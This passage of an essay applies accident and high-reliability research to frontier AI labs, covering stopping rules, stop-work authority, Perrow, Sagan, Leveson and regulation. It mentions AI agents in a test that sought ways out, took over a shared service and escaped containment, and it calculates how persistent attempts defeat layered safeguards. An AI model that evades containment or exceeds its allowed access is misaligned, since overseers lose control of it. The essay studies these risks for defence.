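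The cases support some of these practices better than others. An accident can show what went wrong without a practice, but not that the practice would have prevented it. There are also examples of stop-work authority, change control and outside inspection working, though usually alongside other improvements. For stopping conditions written in advance, the accidents include only failures, and the best working example comes from the software industry.

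Engineers who keep large online services running use what they call an error budget. Suppose a company decides that a service must be available 99.9 per cent of the time. In a 30-day month, the service can then be down for

30 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 ≈ 43 minutes

Once outages have used up the 43 minutes, new features have to wait. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, the method depends on leaders committing themselves before anyone wants to launch something. They can usually still overrule the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and leads to a written review. An AI developer can't have a budget for catastrophes, but it could have one for near misses. For example, one unauthorised connection to the internet might be enough to stop every run that uses the same containment.

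*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on expert interviews to propose rules for a project run by the US government. It recommends requiring staff to report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level at which work must stop, so that managers have time to prepare for a halt. Staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing behind a model had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a prepared list. Reports also have to travel quickly. The paper's example is a system for urgent intelligence that the US government set up in 1959. In its first year, the system cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

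Stop-work authority is simplest when stopping is always safe. Even the lowest-ranking seaman on an aircraft carrier can call off a landing, but Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a seaman can't order one to go ahead. Calling off a landing is nearly always safe at sea because there is little other traffic. At busy airports, pilots who abandoned a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

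Halting a training run is usually like calling off a landing at sea, so a developer can safely let anyone do it. Halting a model that monitors other models is closer to the busy airport case, because those models would run unmonitored, so the developer should work out beforehand which systems have to stop together. Restarting should need more approval than stopping. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff restarted their tests before the leaders of the response understood the agents' messages.

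Requiring people to justify going ahead achieves little if exceptions are routine. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the space shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, among just over 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it or would leave it relying on a backup. NASA formally had to justify every flight, but its staff were so used to exceptions that one more waiver for the O-rings would hardly have stood out. It is therefore worth knowing how many exceptions an AI developer currently has, even if there is a good reason for each one.

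Reviewers can also disagree only as a formality. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites experiments in which appointed devil's advocates had little effect when colleagues saw their objections as part of the procedure. OpenAI's planned dissent reports could have little effect for the same reason. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a dissent channel to resolve each concern as well as record it, with a representative to argue the case of anyone who wishes to stay anonymous.

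A technical authority that has never refused anything may have seen only good proposals, but this becomes less likely as the proposals accumulate. If one proposal in ten deserves refusal, the chance that 30 in a row are all sound is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

An auditor could plant a serious flaw in a safety case and see whether the reviewers reject it, rather than wait for 30 proposals.

Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's plans for returning people to the Moon and found that attempts to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because hurried work had to be redone. Hurrying also made the design much less safe, whereas early attention to safety saved time and money. These results count against the objection that the eight practices slow everyone down, but they come from a simulation by people who favour early safety work, and AI projects may behave differently. Still,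 AI developers also have to redo work, as OpenAI did when it had to replace the model that escaped in September.

### Perrow and the accidents nobody can prevent

The eight practices would be inadequate if some disasters were unavoidable however well people worked. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought this was true of certain technologies. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, explains that two properties make a system vulnerable:

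- *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand.
- *Tight coupling* means that one failure leads rapidly to the next, because there is little slack, the steps have a fixed order and nobody can easily substitute one part for another.

In a system with both properties, a few small failures will eventually combine and defeat the safeguards. Perrow called the result a normal accident, meaning that the possibility is built into the system, not that such accidents are common. His main example was Three Mile Island, where he counted four failures that operators could have handled individually but not together.

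The theory also creates a problem for anyone designing an organisation. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But if the system is also complex, it needs local control as well, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange event. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both, and saw no clear solution except to redesign the technology.

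Adding safeguards may not help, since each one makes the system more complicated. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. An AI developer that uses models to monitor other models takes a similar risk. The monitors need wide access, so a fault in one could affect everything it monitors.

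Perrow wrote that the failures at Three Mile Island, his own example, interacted in ways nobody had foreseen, but two engineers at the reactor's manufacturer had foreseen the most important part of the sequence. He also applied his theory to fewer disasters than people often assume. He did not count Challenger, Bhopal or Chernobyl as normal accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, said the same of the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, where the operator had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

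By that standard, the break-in at Hugging Face was not a normal accident either, since OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May and June. This is mildly encouraging, because the eight practices can prevent accidents that follow a warning.

Perrow's chart of industries puts research firms among complex but loosely coupled systems, where a strange event rarely leads to disaster because people have time to think. An AI company fits this description well while its researchers are choosing an experiment, but it becomes tightly coupled once hundreds of agents are running on connected machines. In July the agents took control of a service that several parts of OpenAI shared, so a problem in one test could affect others.

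A developer can partly choose how tightly its systems are coupled. Perrow recommended dividing systems into modules so that a failure in one doesn't spread. A developer could give each test its own network, use passwords that work nowhere else, and avoid shared services. It would lose some convenience and computing power, but less would depend on how fast people responded.

Perrow's advice was harsher for systems that could cause a catastrophe and can't be divided up. His book ends with a list of signals from catastrophes, one of which is "abandon this, it is beyond your capabilities" (reproduced in CAIDA's *normal accidents*). Some people would put frontier AI in this category. Perrow's theory alone isn't enough to decide whether it belongs there, because that depends on how much harm the models could do and how well engineers can contain them.

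### Sagan's evidence and the high-reliability reply

Researchers who studied high-reliability organisations were more hopeful. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, they became interested in groups where "the first error was the last trial", so people could not learn by making mistakes. Some of these groups had long and nearly clean records. The researchers attributed this to the habits Weick and Sutcliffe describe, along with intensive training and backups for people and equipment. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds continuous vigilance and practice at imagining failures.

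In *The limits of safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which had every reason to be reliable. Using formerly classified archives, he found a series of close calls, some during the Cuban missile crisis. He concluded that backups, discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe. People had covered up some incidents and misunderstood others, so the organisations involved learned less than they should have.

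According to Perrow, Sagan strengthened the theory of normal accidents by showing that people working under great uncertainty can't take in or understand everything that matters. Sagan also showed that groups inside an organisation protect their own interests, even when this makes training useless or leads people to draw the wrong lesson from an accident. Both findings matter for AI, and the second suggests that a product team should not be the only team running an investigation if its launch depends on the outcome.

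Sagan's evidence is better than a list of accidents because it includes the disasters that did not happen. But readers can still interpret it in opposite ways. Leveson and colleagues note that the same near misses could show how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. They also note that no nuclear weapon had detonated accidentally in more than 60 years. If the risk had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of 60 clean years would have been

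0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55

If the risk had been ten times smaller, the chance would have been

0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.94

The clean record therefore favours the smaller risk by less than two to one. An AI developer that wants to know whether it was lucky has to work out what kept each near miss from becoming an accident. If it was one person who happened to notice something odd, the company should not count on that happening again.

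### Leveson's criticism of both sides

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her colleagues thought both sides had misunderstood the systems they were debating. Perrow had graded whole industries, but engineers can build a reactor or an aircraft in many ways. He also rated aircraft as more vulnerable to accidents than most manufacturing, yet airliners rarely crash, while oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The high-reliability researchers cited air traffic control as a tightly coupled system that people had made safe, but it is safe largely because its designers made it loosely coupled, with wide gaps between aircraft that give controllers time to correct a mistake.

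Both sides also treated safety as preventing failures, but an accident can happen when nothing fails. When the legs of NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded during its descent in 1999, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The software, following its specification, treated the signal as a landing and switched off the engines. The lander crashed although every part had worked as intended. OpenAI's agents in ExploitGym were likewise attacking software persistently, as the test demanded, and the accident came from the surroundings in which they did it.

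Leveson's strongest criticism is that the researchers picked organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common, which can't show that the shared habits caused the records. The organisations also had other advantages. By the researchers' own description, people there worked with nearly full knowledge of technology that changed little from year to year. The researchers also watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other dangerous activities.

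SUBSAFE is the one programme that Leveson and colleagues believe has put safety above everything else, but they warn that copying it may not work elsewhere. SUBSAFE covers only flooding and recovery, and a flooded submarine can't carry out its mission, so safety and the mission rarely conflict. The Navy also has no competitors that could put it out of business, whereas an AI developer has several, and a model can be valuable to customers before anyone knows whether it is safe.

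Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. Analysts work out which conditions must always hold, who is responsible for each one, and what information that person can use to check that it still holds. They look especially for places where two people, or a person and a machine, may each believe the other is acting. This may have happened at OpenAI in September, when the automatic shutdown failed. Leveson and colleagues have used the method on spacecraft, missile defence and surgery. They report no comparison of accident rates with and without it, so the evidence for their approach is not obviously stronger than the evidence they criticise.

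Their engineering advice is still useful. They rank backups among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard. For an AI developer, this would mean disconnecting a training environment from the internet before paying for a second monitor to watch the connection.

### Four ways in which AI is different

Crews on an aircraft carrier find out within seconds whether a landing worked, and hospitals can count infections every month. AI developers often get slower feedback or none. A bad habit that a model acquires during training may appear only months later, in a situation nobody tested, or may pass to other models through the material it writes for them. Near-miss reporting and leading indicators both depend on someone noticing a problem. They will work for unauthorised connections and unread alerts, which leave records, but much less well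 for faults in a model's aims.

Frontier AI development is also research. Perrow observed that people in a university value unexpected interactions, and so do people in an AI laboratory, where a surprising result may lead to a breakthrough. On a carrier's deck, by contrast, anything unexpected is a reason to stop. An AI researcher has to treat a surprising result both as a finding to pursue and as a possible warning, but her career depends mainly on the findings, so it would help if someone else had the job of classifying surprises.

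Because its work is research, an AI developer's technical authority also has few proven standards to apply, unlike the Navy's. It could still ask the team what they expect the next model to do, and stop the work if the model does something else. This would show when the people training the model no longer understood it, though it wouldn't prove that the model was safe.

The hazards change with each model, whereas aircraft carriers saw only a few major changes in 75 years, and the Navy introduced most of them slowly. A set of known remedies, like the checklist doctors use for inserting a central line, can become obsolete when a new model arrives. Practices that control how decisions are made last longer. For example, a rule against restarting a run without new evidence can stay the same while the evidence it requires changes.

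The greatest difference is that an AI system may act against its safeguards. O-rings and pipes fail, but they don't look for a way round the repair. OpenAI's agents did look for ways out when they were stuck, and this undermines the usual argument for having several safeguards. Two independent barriers that each fail once in a hundred attempts may be good protection against random faults, since they fail together only once in ten thousand. An agent that makes 10,000 different attempts has a chance of getting through of

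1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Ten thousand attempts is not many for software that runs day and night. A capable agent would also learn from its failures and do better than chance.

Industry has often relied on a kind of luck to avoid catastrophe, and a persistent agent could remove it. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest town happened to be favourable. Perrow concluded that catastrophes are rare because many things have to go wrong together. An agent searching for a combination of failures that causes a catastrophe doesn't have to wait for them to coincide by chance.

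For this problem, computer security and prison security may be better guides than refineries, since people in those fields expect an opponent who adapts. Adaptation also makes tests of a model's behaviour less reliable, which is another reason to depend mainly on evidence about what the model can reach.

These differences affect some of the eight practices more than others. Advance stopping conditions, stop-work authority and the burden of proof transfer best, because people can use them without understanding exactly how a model might fail. Change control transfers well to networks and permissions. Leading indicators, near-miss reporting and technical authority need a better theory of how AI fails before they can be as useful as they are elsewhere. Outside inspectors need that theory too, although they can already check whether the company follows its own procedures.

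### Verification teams as a model

The engineer who told Arnold about verification teams suggested comparing AI developers with companies that make new, complicated products in which a fault can be ruinous. He thought high-reliability organisations were the wrong comparison. A chip with too many bugs can waste billions of dollars and put the company that designed it out of business. The verification team's job is to find as many important faults as possible every day, on a tight schedule lasting several years. Senior people, including the chief executive, then review the evidence and decide whether to release the product, wait or release a limited version.

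Makers of self-driving cars also proceed in stages. A car may at first drive only in certain districts, in good weather and at certain hours. Before the company relaxes any of these limits, it extends its tests and updates the safety case.

This organisational model fits AI better than a carrier does in one important respect, because its people expect the product to keep changing. The team also succeeds by finding faults, so its members have less reason to fill in forms for show. But they mostly test a product before customers use it, and an AI model can do harm while still in training. They can also test a car against roads and weather that engineers understand fairly well.

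The self-driving industry's record is also mixed. In 2018 an Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle and killed her. Uber had put a safety driver in the car as a backup, and prosecutors charged the driver. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that people generally make poor backups for automation because their attention fades when they have nothing to do. An AI developer would have the same problem with an employee who watches thousands of harmless alerts.

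A developer probably needs both a verification team and an independent technical authority. The team is good at finding faults, but in the engineer's account it does not decide what the company does about them. If the chief executive can release the product despite an unresolved fault, the company still needs someone who can refuse the release and cannot be overruled.

### Whether only regulation creates such organisations

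Another reader of Arnold's essay argued that companies develop serious safety practices only when outsiders force them to. He predicted that any company with highly developed risk management would turn out to be subject to regulation. He allowed for some exceptions, but thought that AI companies would probably fail to regulate themselves.

The nuclear industry's history largely supports him. Its companies founded INPO only after an accident that might have ended the industry, and INPO needed the NRC to shut a plant. SUBSAFE fits less well, because the Navy imposed it on itself after 129 people died, and no outside regulator enforced it. Error budgets are a clearer exception, since software companies adopted them without any law requiring it. An outage costs a company money immediately, so it has its own reasons to prevent one. *Unsafe at any AUC* similarly argues that a company may bind itself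 where safety serves its long-term interest, but that the pressure has to come from outside where the two conflict.

The prediction also doesn't cover the many regulated companies with poor practices, such as BP, Boeing and the owner of Davis-Besse. Regulation may be necessary for most companies, but it is clearly not enough. Arnold himself expected rules written by real officials to fall short of what a safe AI developer needs, and rules with no obvious purpose to make engineers resentful.

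Regulation can also help by creating work for inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that independent laboratories for testing consumer products emerged once enough customers wanted their services, and expresses the hope that the same will happen with AI auditors. If the law required every frontier developer to be audited, people would have a reason to train as auditors.

### Two papers from 2026 on AI companies

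Two papers apply this research directly to AI, and they recommend different changes to companies. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that managers can't install a culture like an operating system, and explains that a company must also agree in advance to accept small losses to avoid large ones. A good culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the decision holds depends on whether the airline has already made that agreement. If it hasn't, people will argue about each case again, usually under pressure.

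The paper's example of Silicon Valley Bank shows what can happen to a good leading indicator without such an agreement. The bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and then changed the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, and its customers withdrew their money so fast that it collapsed.

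The warning about culture agrees with the evidence from hospitals, where staff surveys improved without any demonstrated fall in serious harm. But the paper is a synthesis of earlier research and includes no observation of an AI developer at work. It also makes at least one doubtful claim, that the submarine USS Scorpion was covered by SUBSAFE, which Sullivan's testimony contradicts. The paper rejects speculation about future AI as a distraction from present harms, though most of its advice would be useful for both.

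Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the normalisation of deviance. They identify four pressures behind it and find each of them in AI:

- *Production pressure:* companies race one another, so people who urge caution have to justify the delay.
- *False assurance from past success:* each release that causes no disaster makes it harder to demand more from the next.
- *Structural secrecy:* safety staff and product staff work apart, and worrying results may not reach the people who decide.
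- *Weakening oversight:* companies write the rules for their own models and judge whether they have followed them.

They recommend safety staff who can halt a release, written replies to every objection, and anonymous, blame-free reporting modelled on a system that American aviation uses. They also recommend that, before a release, teams imagine it has ended in disaster and write down how that happened.

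Barkett and colleagues' evidence has the same weakness that Leveson found in the high-reliability research, in reverse. They chose three famous disasters and looked for what the organisations had in common, but successful organisations may face the same four pressures. They acknowledge that their cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in five industries, but those studies had all set out to apply the idea.

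They acknowledge that they have no proof in the case of AI. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, but this could happen at a company that was learning as well as at one that was becoming careless. They suggest looking at what prompts the policy changes. A company that is learning would revise its policies after new safety findings, while one that is normalising deviance would loosen them after competitive events, such as a rival's release.

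Researchers could start on this now, but the test needs care. Suppose a company has loosened its policy six times, each time within a month of a rival's major release. If such months cover a third of the calendar, the chance of this happening by coincidence is

(1/3)⁶ ≈ 1 in 700

If rivals release models so often that such months cover 90 per cent of the calendar, the chance is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

When AI developers are racing faster, researchers can learn less from the dates of a company's changes. Researchers would then have to read the reasons the company gave for each change and check whether the safety evidence it cited existed at the time. California's SB 53 should make this easier, because large developers now have to publish their reasons.
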